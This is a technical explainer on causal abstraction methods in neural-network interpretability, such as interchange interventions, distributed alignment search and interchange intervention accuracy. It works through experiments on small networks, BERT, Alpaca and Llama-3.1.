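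The base input (1, 1, 0, 1) gives first-layer activations (0, 0, 0, 1), so a is 0 and b is 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means C = 0. A source input that begins (1, 0) sets h1 to 1 and h2 to 0. Copying these two values into the base run changes its first-layer activations to (1, 0, 0, 1), so a and b are both 1. The sum inside the last ReLU is then 0 − 1.98, so the output is 0 and C = 1, as the algorithm predicts.

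With inputs of 0 and 1, |a − b| would give the right answers without the subtraction. The subtraction matters in the larger network, where two numbers encode each shape, and a and b are the distances between the shapes in each pair. A pentagon and a square are 1.58 apart, while a pentagon and a triangle are 1.30 apart. Both pairs mismatch, so the answer should be yes, but |a − b| is 0.28. Subtracting 0.99 × 2.89 makes the result negative, and the output is 0 as required. This network has 81 possible inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks them all, and the network and the algorithm always agree.

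### Merging values

Geiger and colleagues show that the maps in a constructive abstraction always break down into three steps: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For the hand-wired network, we drop the second layer, merge h1 and h2 into one variable, and merge its values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different". The result describes the network correctly only if the merged values have the same effect on the rest of it.

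One of their examples fails on this point. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers by taking half the sum of ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 + x2. They merge the first two neurons into a yes-or-no variable that records whether x1 is at least as large as x2, and they describe the network as checking this and then passing on x1 or x2. They present this as a constructive abstraction, but a swap shows that it is not. With the base (1, 3) and the source (5, 1), the algorithm predicts that the output after the swap will be the base's first number, 1, because the first number is larger in the source. But the two neurons hold 4 and 0 in the source, so the network outputs (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4. The output depends on the size of the difference, which the merged variable does not record.

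Activations that no input produces cause another difficulty. In the hand-wired network, h1 and h2 are never both positive, but an experimenter could set both to 1. The map for B1 would translate this as "same" because the two are equal, but the next layer would receive a = 2 and treat the pair as different. This pairing fails Beckers and Halpern's definition, which requires each map to cover every combination of values. Geiger and colleagues let the maps leave some combinations untranslated, so (1, 1) can count neither for nor against the match. Matches are then easier to establish, but they apply only to the values that the researcher has chosen to translate.

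For interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues propose constructing the maps from ordinary runs. They label each state of a group with the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. The match fails if two inputs produce the same state but need different labels, as happens when the neuron h1 alone is the candidate for B1.

The layer that only relays A1 and A2 passes because it holds a different state for each first pair, so no state needs two labels. Constructive abstraction restricts how a researcher groups variables, but the equation is the only restriction on how they group values.

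### Approximate abstraction

Constructive abstraction requires an exact match, but useful scientific models are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) takes its main example from climate science. Chalupka and colleagues had summarised wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific in a model with two variables. One state of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, but the model's predictions were only roughly right. An approximate abstraction allows the two sides of the equation to differ, as long as the researcher measures by how much.

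Beckers and colleagues measure the mismatch between two models by the largest difference that any allowed intervention produces. Geiger and colleagues generalise this into a score that depends on three choices: how to measure the similarity of two high-level states, how likely each intervention is, and which statistic to report. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. If we round 17 and 25 down before adding them, we get 10 + 20 = 30, but their true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The high-level answer is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The largest error is therefore 10, and the average is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely.

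The usual score in interpretability is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level algorithm predicts. Similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. IIA compares only outputs, whereas the equation for exact transformation covers every variable in H.

The score also depends heavily on which bases and sources the researcher chooses. Suppose we wrongly take h1 alone to be B1 in the hand-wired network and test all 256 combinations of a base and a source. The output matches the algorithm's prediction in 176 of them, so the IIA is about 69%. Swapping both neurons gives 100%, and swapping nothing gives 50%. But if every source began (1, 0), swapping h1 alone would also give 100%. If every source were identical to its base, the IIA would equal the network's ordinary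 accuracy on the task, whatever part we swapped. A reported IIA therefore means little unless the researcher says how they chose the bases and sources.

### Abstraction under translation

Constructive abstraction cannot handle variables that lie along directions, because two directions usually involve the same neurons and no neuron may belong to two groups. Geiger and colleagues therefore re-describe L before grouping its variables. They use an invertible function, often called an alignment map (unrelated to AI alignment), that turns each state of L into a new list of values. Because the function is invertible, the new description contains all the information in the old one. We find the rules of the re-described model by translating a state back into the old description, applying L's rules and translating the result forward again.

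In one of their examples, a network outputs 1 if its inputs x1 and x2 are both 1, but its hidden layer holds the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. To two decimal places, the hidden neurons are

n1 = 0.94x1 + 0.34x2 and n2 = −0.34x1 + 0.94x2.

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered inputs and checks whether the sum is 2. Suppose the high-level algorithm stores x1 in variable P and x2 in variable Q, and outputs 1 if both are 1.

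Pairing n1 with P and n2 with Q fails, even though each of the four possible inputs gives n1 a different value and a probe could therefore read x1 from n1 without error. Take the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0). P is 1 in both, so replacing its base value with its source value should leave the output at 1. But the same replacement in n1 lowers it from 1.28 to 0.94, the recovered sum drops to 1.56, and the output changes to 0.

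If we first rotate the hidden state back, the two new coordinates are exactly x1 and x2, and we can swap either one separately. With the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 0), swapping the first coordinate changes the neurons from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94). Neither new activation occurred in the base or source run. The swap changes P by moving both neurons at once, along a single direction.

H is an abstraction under translation of L if some alignment map re-describes L so that H is a constructive abstraction of the result. The definition depends on the class of permitted maps, which might contain only rotations, all invertible linear functions, or all invertible functions. A rotation was enough for the trained equality network, and researchers usually learn such rotations from data.

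### A circuit that never computes B2

The circuit with D1 and D2 needs a more unusual re-description than a rotation. D1 holds B1 and D2 holds the final answer, so no variable holds B2. D2 does not determine B2, since D2 can be 1 whether or not the second pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues recover B2 by keeping D1 as it is and replacing D2 with a variable that is 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise:

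| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has a different pair of values on the right, so the map is invertible. The new variable equals B2 because D2 already contains the result of comparing the two pairs. The second pair has the same relation as the first if that result is yes, and the opposite relation if it is no. In the new description, B2 depends only on A3 and A4, and C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, so the circuit is the equality algorithm.

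Setting B1 therefore requires changing both D1 and D2. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. If we set B1 to 0 and leave B2 alone, the matching row of the table has (0, 0) in its last two columns, which gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. C becomes 1, as the algorithm predicts. To set B1 to 0 on every input, the experimenter fixes D1 at 0 and gives D2 the rule "1 if A3 and A4 differ". To set B2 to 0, the experimenter leaves D1 alone and gives D2 the rule "1 if A1 and A2 differ".

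Geiger and colleagues call an operation that turns a model's old rules into new ones an interventional. For example, setting the tens digit of a number to 4 turns 127 into 147 and 385 into 345, so the result still depends on how the model computed the number. They accept a set of interventionals only if it behaves like a set of ordinary interventions. When two of them target different variables, their order must not matter, and when they target the same variable, the later one must override the earlier one. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 fails the second test because a second flip restores the original value. The operations for B1 and B2 pass both tests. Setting both variables to 0, in either order, leaves D1 at 0 and D2 at 1.

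Whether the circuit implements the algorithm depends on the class of permitted maps, because no linear re-description of D1 and D2 would work. Suppose one did, with a coordinate u for B1 and a coordinate v for B2. D2 would then be a weighted sum, pu + qv. Let u₀ and u₁ be values of u that mean B1 = 0 and B1 = 1, and let v₀ and v₁ be the corresponding values for B2. Since C copies D2 and should be 1 only when B1 equals B2, the algorithm requires four equations:

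- pu₁ + qv₁ = 1
- pu₀ + qv₀ = 1
- pu₁ + qv₀ = 0
- pu₀ + qv₁ = 0

Adding the first two gives 2 and adding the last two gives 0, yet both sums equal p(u₀ + u₁) + q(v₀ + v₁). The circuit therefore does not implement the equality algorithm if we permit only linear maps of D1 and D2, but it does if we permit every invertible map. Researchers who agree about every variable and rule in the circuit can still disagree about whether it implements the algorithm, because they permit different maps.

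### No computation without abstraction

Geiger and colleagues apply the definition to computation in general, including in brains and chips. Their principle "No computation without abstraction" states that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of that system. The name echoes Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Since the definition relates two causal models, anyone who applies it to a brain must first describe the brain as a causal model.

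The principle is at first offered only as a necessary condition, for two reasons. First, some philosophers think a system runs an algorithm only if its internal states represent the right things. On that view, an operation should count as setting B1 only if it acts on something that represents whether the first pair matches. Second, the operations may be unnatural or too complicated. The circuit with D1 and D2 serves as a test case for this second concern. If a child solved the equality task the way this circuit does, we might hesitate to explain the child's success by saying that the child had judged whether the two faces match.

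Later in the same paper they lean towards treating the condition as sufficient too. An abstraction under translation gives an experimenter a way to produce the effect of setting B1 or B2, and on an interventionist view, a causal explanation should provide that kind of control. For explaining only one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand. They would restrict the maps further when researchers want to predict what a system will do on new inputs.

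Their argument is more convincing for control than for identification. A method for producing the effects of B1 is useful even if it requires rewiring half the circuit, but it does not show that the circuit used B1 before the rewiring. Sutter and colleagues proved that if every invertible map is permitted, then under fairly mild assumptions such a method exists for any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network.

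## Experiments on small networks and networks with a known algorithm

In practice, researchers decide which maps to permit before they look for a match. The earliest studies permitted very few, requiring a high-level variable to correspond to one whole hidden vector at one layer and one token position.

### Searching among whole vectors

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tried this on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, with one word more general than the other, such as "plants" and "flowers". Children who are holding flowers are holding plants, but "not" reverses the inference, so children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. The high-level algorithm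 has one internal variable, lexrel, which records whether the first word implies the second. It outputs lexrel if the sentences contain no "not", and the reverse if they do.

BERT at first answered only 2.2% of the negated pairs correctly, much as if the "not" were absent. After further training on negated sentences, it answered 90% correctly, even though the test used words that did not appear in those sentences.

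The candidates for lexrel were 36 vectors, one at each of 12 layers for each of three tokens: the changed word in the first sentence, the changed word in the second, and a special token that BERT uses to give its answer. A small probe could read lexrel accurately from 34 of them, so probing did little to narrow the search. Testing one candidate fully takes a swap for every ordered pair of examples, about 7 million in all. Doing this for all 36 would have taken too much computation, so Geiger and colleagues sampled swaps for every candidate and ran the full test only on the most promising one, the third-layer vector of the changed word in the second sentence.

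Not every swap there matched the algorithm, so they looked for groups of examples in which every swap did. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together about 9% of the dataset. If each swap independently had a 50% chance of success, groups of more than 20 would almost never occur. But swaps between similar sentences are unlikely to be independent, and the largest group used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. The result is good evidence that the vector carries something like lexrel for some families of words, but it does not show that BERT runs the algorithm in general.

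In 2021 the same line of research moved to MQNLI, a harder set of sentence pairs. The solver has to work out, for example, that "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". A natural algorithm compares matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and combines the results. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT answered about 90% of the test questions. Swaps showed that BERT partly represented the relations between phrases, but a simpler network showed no such structure.

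### Distributed alignment search

A search among whole vectors misses any variable that occupies only part of a vector, and a search among groups of neurons quickly becomes too large, since there are 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced both searches with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the hidden state by gradient descent.

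The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions k that each high-level variable may occupy. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation R and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to predict the answer for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden states h_base and h_source at the chosen layer.
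3. Rotate both states, which gives Rh_base and Rh_source.
4. Replace the first k entries of Rh_base with the first k entries of Rh_source.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run in place of h_base, and let the later layers run as usual.
6. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R slightly to reduce the difference.

Steps 3 to 5 give the later layers the hidden state

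h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where P₁ keeps the first k entries and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. If the algorithm has two internal variables, each has its own block of entries and can take its value from its own source. For the network in the previous section that rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, a successful search would find a rotation that undoes this one.

DAS keeps the network's weights frozen, so it doesn't train the network to follow the algorithm, but only searches for a place where swaps already have the right effects. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version for large models that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

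DAS tests algorithms that the researcher proposes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of search "what-then-where", because the researcher first says what the network computes and then looks for where it does so. If the researcher never tries the right algorithm, DAS can only measure how well the wrong ones fit.

### What counts as a good score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. It is defined over every ordered pair of a base input and a source input. N possible inputs give N² pairs, which is usually too many to test, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

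A swap that does nothing can score much higher than 50%, the usual chance level for a task with two equally common answers, if the algorithm rarely predicts a change. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two hidden neurons are the candidates for two variables that each store one input. The network answers every input correctly and has an IIA of 81.25%. But the algorithm predicts a changed answer in only 8 of the 32 possible swaps, so swaps that did nothing would score 75%. Working through the weights shows that the network gets only 4 of those 8 changes right.

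An algorithm that fits well on some inputs and badly on others can also produce an intermediate score. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each of the three parts was true half the time. They used DAS to look for the final answer inside the network and found a candidate at one early position, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then linked two inputs whenever swaps worked in both directions and looked for densely linked groups, much as the 2020 study had done. In one group, "o1 and o2" was nearly always false, so the answer depended almost entirely on o3.

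A candidate that carried only o3 would produce a score close to the one Li and colleagues found. The swap gives the predicted answer whenever o3 is true in the source, which is half the time. When o3 is false, it still does if the base and source agree on "o1 and o2", as they do in five cases out of eight. That makes about 81% in total, if the three parts are independent. The failed swaps were more informative here than the overall score. Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable, found a near-perfect match for it, and repeated the process to recover the parts of the formula.

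### Hierarchical equality in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to hierarchical equality. They trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples in which each object was a list of random numbers. The network classified every test example correctly, including examples with objects that were not in the training data. They then looked for B1 and B2, the variables for whether the objects in each pair are equal. The DAS rows below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer.

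| Candidates for B1 and B2 | IIA, layer 1 | IIA, layer 2 | IIA, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension each | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 2 dimensions each | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 8 dimensions each | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Best block of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons nearest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, DAS found a much better match than either set of neurons. In the later layers it found little, as we would expect if the network had already combined the two verdicts into an answer. A network with 32 neurons per layer gave similar results, with a best score of 0.99.

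The evidence against a match with neurons is weaker than the evidence for a match after rotation. The search covered only blocks of adjacent neurons, although their order within a layer is arbitrary. The neurons nearest to the learned rotation scored higher than these blocks, so the search probably missed better groups. The smaller network has only 12,870 ways to assign eight neurons to each verdict, few enough to test them all. The DAS scores may also be too high, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that DAS trained on.

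The score of 0.97 with 2 dimensions each for B1 and B2 is better evidence that the network had compared the objects than the perfect score with 8 dimensions each. With 8 dimensions each, B1 and B2 fill the entire layer. Each object in this network is a list of four numbers, so each half of the layer has exactly enough room for both objects in a pair, and a layer that relayed them without comparing them would pass every swap. A linear code cannot fit those eight independent numbers into 2 dimensions.

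Geiger and colleagues tested whether the subspace that DAS had found for B1 merely relayed the pair of objects. They trained a second rotation inside it to look for a part that carried the first object alone. If the subspace merely relayed the pair, swapping that part should make the network behave as if only the first object had changed. The scores were 0.50 and 0.51, no better than chance. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step always gives the right answer, but it also scored poorly, at most 0.55 in any layer. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network had computed an abstract relation of equality. This conclusion holds for rotations, and later researchers reran the experiment with non-linear maps.

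As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They concluded that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure. The results from the small networks support this conclusion, but those from the large networks call for caution, because these networks could not do the task and so had no working algorithm for DAS to find. A high IIA in a very wide layer may partly reflect the number of directions available to DAS.

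### A perfect match that was really two words

The second experiment with DAS again used BERT and the sentences about plants and flowers. The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain "not" and another for lexrel. In the ninth layer, DAS found 256 dimensions for each variable and reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the nearest neurons. By the usual test, lexrel had a clear location in the network.

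The same check for relaying gave a very different result here. Inside a subspace for lexrel, Geiger and colleagues found a part that carried the identity of one of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace held both words' identities side by side. It had passed the swaps for lexrel because later layers could compare the two words.

This is the relayed pair from the equality task, but in a network that nobody had designed to contain one. The subspace had perfect IIA, and only a second experiment on what it was made of revealed the difference. A researcher who only needs to control BERT's answers can ignore that difference, but one who wants to know where BERT works out that flowers are plants would have identified the wrong place from IIA alone.

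### Training a network to run an algorithm

Researchers can check a method against a known answer if they build the algorithm into the network. They can do this with interchange intervention training, the earlier method from which DAS took its training signal. The researcher decides in advance which neurons will play which role, and gradient descent changes the network's weights, which DAS keeps fixed, until swaps on those neurons have the predicted effects. Geiger and colleagues proved that if the error falls to zero, the network matches the algorithm on every swap of a single variable. In the small "true only if both are true" network, one training step raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

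They also used interchange intervention training on images of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions. For example, the top-right digit was never a 1, 2 or 3. An ordinary network answered 99.1% of the training images correctly but none of the test images, and its IIA fell from 88.8% to 20.6%. With this training, the network answered 93.9% of the test images correctly, with an IIA of 94.9%.

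Much of that improvement depended on adding swaps between positions to the training, such as copying the internal state for the bottom-left digit into the place for the top-right one. These swaps exposed the later layers to digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Without the swaps, the IIA was 99.5% on the training images but 16.9% on the test images, and the network answered almost no test images correctly. The nearly perfect match on the training images therefore did not carry over to the test images, even though the network had been trained to produce it.

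On MQNLI, BERT models trained on extra examples answered perfectly but had very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while models trained with interchange interventions came close to 100% on both measures. But the low IIA does not prove that the first models lacked the algorithm, because they might have run it in a part of the network that the interventions did not test.

### Networks compiled from programs

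A more direct way to get a network with a known algorithm is to set its weights from a program. A tool called Tracr does this by translating short programs into transformers, the type of network that most language models use. But these networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features overlap in superposition. A method for identifying features could do well on them by exploiting these properties.

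In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine known algorithms with more realistic weights. They trained new transformers to have the same circuits as Tracr's networks, where a circuit is the components that carry out the algorithm and the connections between them. Ordinary interchange intervention training was not enough, because it never swaps the values of nodes that have no role in the algorithm. Suppose one node computes 3x + 2, as the algorithm requires, while two spare nodes add x and −x to the output. The spare nodes cancel out, so the answers are right and swapping the first node's value has the predicted effect. But swapping the value of either spare node alone changes the output.

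Gupta and colleagues' stricter version of the training also swaps the spare parts and penalises any change in the output. In tests on 16 tasks, spare parts often affected the output after ordinary training, but not after strict training. However, the output did change when the team set spare parts to zero instead of swapping them. They acknowledged that the built-in circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers distrust zeroing because it can put a network into states it never normally enters.

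The finished collection has 86 transformers. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main ones to compare how accurately five circuit-finding methods identify the connections between components that belong to the built-in circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than three of the others. Earlier comparisons had found no clear difference between ACDC and one of those three, subnetwork probing, but on the new networks the difference was large (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, did about as well as ACDC.

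This ranking may partly result from how the networks were made. Strict training left them with very small gradients, which could put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one small task. Their circuits consist of whole attention heads and layers, so the benchmark tests only whether a method can find the right components, not the right direction within one. Gupta and colleagues did not test DAS or sparse autoencoders, and suggested building algorithms into subspaces so that future benchmarks could test them.

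Building a known algorithm into a network guarantees only that the network has at least one correct description. If a method returned a different algorithm that passed all the same swap tests, a benchmark would mark it wrong, even though it might also be valid.

### Other methods as forms of matching

Several other methods test a hypothesis about a network by changing its internal states. In activation patching, researchers often check only whether the output moves towards the answer for the source input. This amounts to testing an algorithm with a single internal variable that carries whatever determines the answer. Such a test can locate useful information, but it gives little evidence of how the network computed it.

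The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, which makes only swaps that should not change the network's answer. In the hand-wired equality network, for example, it can replace (1, 0) with (0, 1) in the first two neurons, because both states mean "different".

Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev (2023), in *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods*, explain that causal scrubbing is stricter than IIA in one respect. If a component feeds two later components, scrubbing can give each of them a value from a different input, creating combinations that ordinary swaps cannot. But scrubbing compares outputs only after averaging them over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

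Both methods check only the final output, so even an IIA of 100% does not establish a causal abstraction. Jenner and colleagues give the extreme case of a network and an algorithm that both always produce the same constant output, where the algorithm passes whatever its internal steps are. They compare both methods with a third, which translates the internal values explicitly and checks each step of the computation against the next.

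Sparse autoencoders start without an algorithm. They compute a long list of values from a hidden state x, f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), which re-describes x much as the rotation in DAS does. But they can only approximately reconstruct x from the list, so some information is lost. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises a large sum of the entries. It involves no swaps and does not require the entries to correspond to variables that the network uses. A researcher still has to pair an entry with a variable in an algorithm and test the pairing by intervention.

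The two approaches can be combined. In the "(o1 and o2) or o3" task, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on a sparse autoencoder's values to predict which group a new input belonged to, and therefore whether the candidate for the final answer could be trusted on that input. Its predictions largely agreed with those of a classifier that had the true values of o1, o2 and o3.

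## Experiments on pretrained language models

Nobody trains a general-purpose language model to run a particular algorithm for checking prices or adding months. Such a model has no built-in circuit to check a proposed algorithm against, so researchers have to propose several algorithms that could produce its answers and test which one best predicts the effects of swapping its internal activations.

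### Price ranges in Alpaca

An early attempt used Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters that is small and dated by current standards. In *Interpretability at Scale*, the researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time, after they had left out very narrow and very wide ranges on which it made more errors. They compared four algorithms that always give the right answer:

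- Store whether the amount is above the lower limit, and check the upper limit in the last step.
- Store whether it is above the lower limit and, separately, whether it is below the upper limit.
- Store the midpoint of the range, and then check whether the amount is close enough to it.
- Store both limits together, and make all the comparisons in the last step.

Alpaca's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, too many to try every subspace size with ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS). The researchers therefore used Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation R. For a single variable, the swap becomes

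h_new = R⁻¹((1 − M) ∘ Rh_base + M ∘ Rh_source),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. M gives each rotated coordinate a weight that is close to 1 between two movable boundaries and close to 0 outside them. Gradient descent moves the boundaries while their edges gradually sharpen, and for testing the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
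|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower limit, below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The yes-or-no variables appeared around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount, and each occupied only 5–10% of the hidden state. The first two algorithms are compatible, since a network that stores both yes-or-no variables also stores the first one. The low scores of the other two algorithms are evidence against them only at the locations the researchers searched. The search began at the first digit of the amount, after the prompt had already stated both limits. Alpaca may well store the limits at those earlier tokens, where attention heads could read them when the model processes the amount.

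The match carried over to new conditions. When the researchers trained the rotation on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51, the IIA stayed at about 0.95. It was 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On an untrained network of the same design, Boundless DAS reached at most 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. In that network, the researchers could just as easily find a subspace that produced the words "dog" and "give". None of these accidental matches held when the prompts changed.

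The IIA on examples that Alpaca got wrong is weaker evidence than it looks. It was still 0.71 for the two verdicts. The researchers compared this with a task accuracy of 0 and suggested that Alpaca used the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right output. But a swap that does nothing counts as a success if Alpaca wrongly says yes and the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the correct answer to yes.

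### Which units work best

Different teams used to test their methods on different tasks, which made the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, the algorithms and the pairs of inputs. One part tests how well methods locate a given variable. The simplest method swaps the whole hidden state, while DAS learns its own directions to swap. Three others each learn to select units from a ready-made set: neurons (here, the individual entries of the hidden state), principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

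In the multiple-choice task, the benchmark separates two variables that usually go together, the position of the right option and its letter. In the example prompt, a box is brown and the model has to pick its colour from the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option, here the fourth, and then looks up its letter. Suppose that in the source, the right option comes second and has the letter K. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer K instead, so one subspace cannot pass both tests.

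The benchmark also includes part of RAVEL, a 2024 dataset of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. If the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo, swapping the country should change the answer about the country to Japan but leave the answer about the continent as Europe. Half the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about the others, so a subspace that carries everything about the city fails the second half.

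These are the IIAs in percent for Llama-3.1 8B. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the IIA at the best layer.

| Units swapped | Position of right option | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
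| Whole hidden state | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

DAS used 16 dimensions for the position and 512 dimensions, an eighth of the hidden state, for each attribute of a city. Its lead is unsurprising, because it was the only method that built its units to fit the algorithm. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is more informative, because the same kind of training selected both sets of units. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and they did worse on these three variables. This is a serious challenge to the hope that sparse autoencoders recover a network's natural units. However, the result applies only to the publicly available autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested and to variables that humans chose, so the autoencoders may still capture other variables well.

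*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used the benchmark. One team added non-linear steps to DAS training and raised the best score for country in Llama from 64% to 79%. Arad and colleagues warned that a flexible enough method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, as powerful probes can. They asked for further controls before anyone treats the gain as a better account of Llama.

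### What a score of 80% means

A swap that does nothing scores about 50% on the RAVEL questions, because it gets every question about the other attributes right. DAS's 64% for country could mean that it left those answers intact but changed the country in only 28% of the cases where it should change, or that it succeeded 64% of the time on both kinds of question. Similarly, an overall score of 80% could mean that only 60% of the required changes succeeded. For Alpaca, however, 80% would be close to the practical limit, since the model answered only 85% of the questions correctly. Mueller and colleagues avoid that limit by leaving out inputs that the model gets wrong.

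With a baseline near 50%, a score of 80% supports only the claim that, on pairs like those tested, swapping this subspace usually has the effect the algorithm predicts. Rival algorithms that score clearly lower on the same subspace describe it less well, but any algorithm that predicts the same outputs for the same swaps is equally well supported. The score also does not mean that the model follows the algorithm on four out of five inputs, because the failures may be scattered or, as in the "(o1 and o2) or o3" task, concentrated in one group of inputs.

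Even the best score in a comparison can be poor. The benchmark includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found four attention heads that carry both the name of the giver and its position in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues predicted how strongly GPT-2 would prefer Mary to John with the formula

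0.048 + 2.005p + 0.768t,

where p is 1 if the position is unchanged and −1 if the swap inverts it, and t does the same for the name. DAS, with 32 dimensions for each variable, gave the lowest error of all the methods. For the name, its mean squared error was 2.08, compared with 2.82 for swapping whole heads. But this means the prediction was typically off by about 1.4, while inverting the name changes the prediction by only 1.5. Some of this error may come from differences between sentences that the formula ignores.

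### Counting months in Llama

A high score for a variable does not show which algorithm uses it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Arithmetic in the Wild* by asking Llama-3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier work had shown that language models place the months around a circle in their hidden states, with December next to January, so Llama might answer by moving six steps around the circle. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

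Feucht and colleagues first used DAS at the last token of the prompt. If the base is about "two months after April" and the source is about "six months after October", replacing the base's starting month with the source's should produce December, two months after October. Swapping an 8-dimensional subspace just before the MLP of layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately, gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the answer reached nearly 100%. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums followed much the same pattern, with 16 dimensions for hours and sums.

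This sharp change shows where the calculation happens, but it fits either algorithm, since both turn a starting month and a number of steps into a new month. The algorithms differ in whether layer 18 produces 14 or February's place on the circle. To find out which it produces, Feucht and colleagues made swaps between tasks, using the subspaces for both answers. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama often answered February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Random guessing among twelve months would succeed about 8% of the time. For months, the swaps worked about as often as Llama answered comparable questions correctly without intervention.

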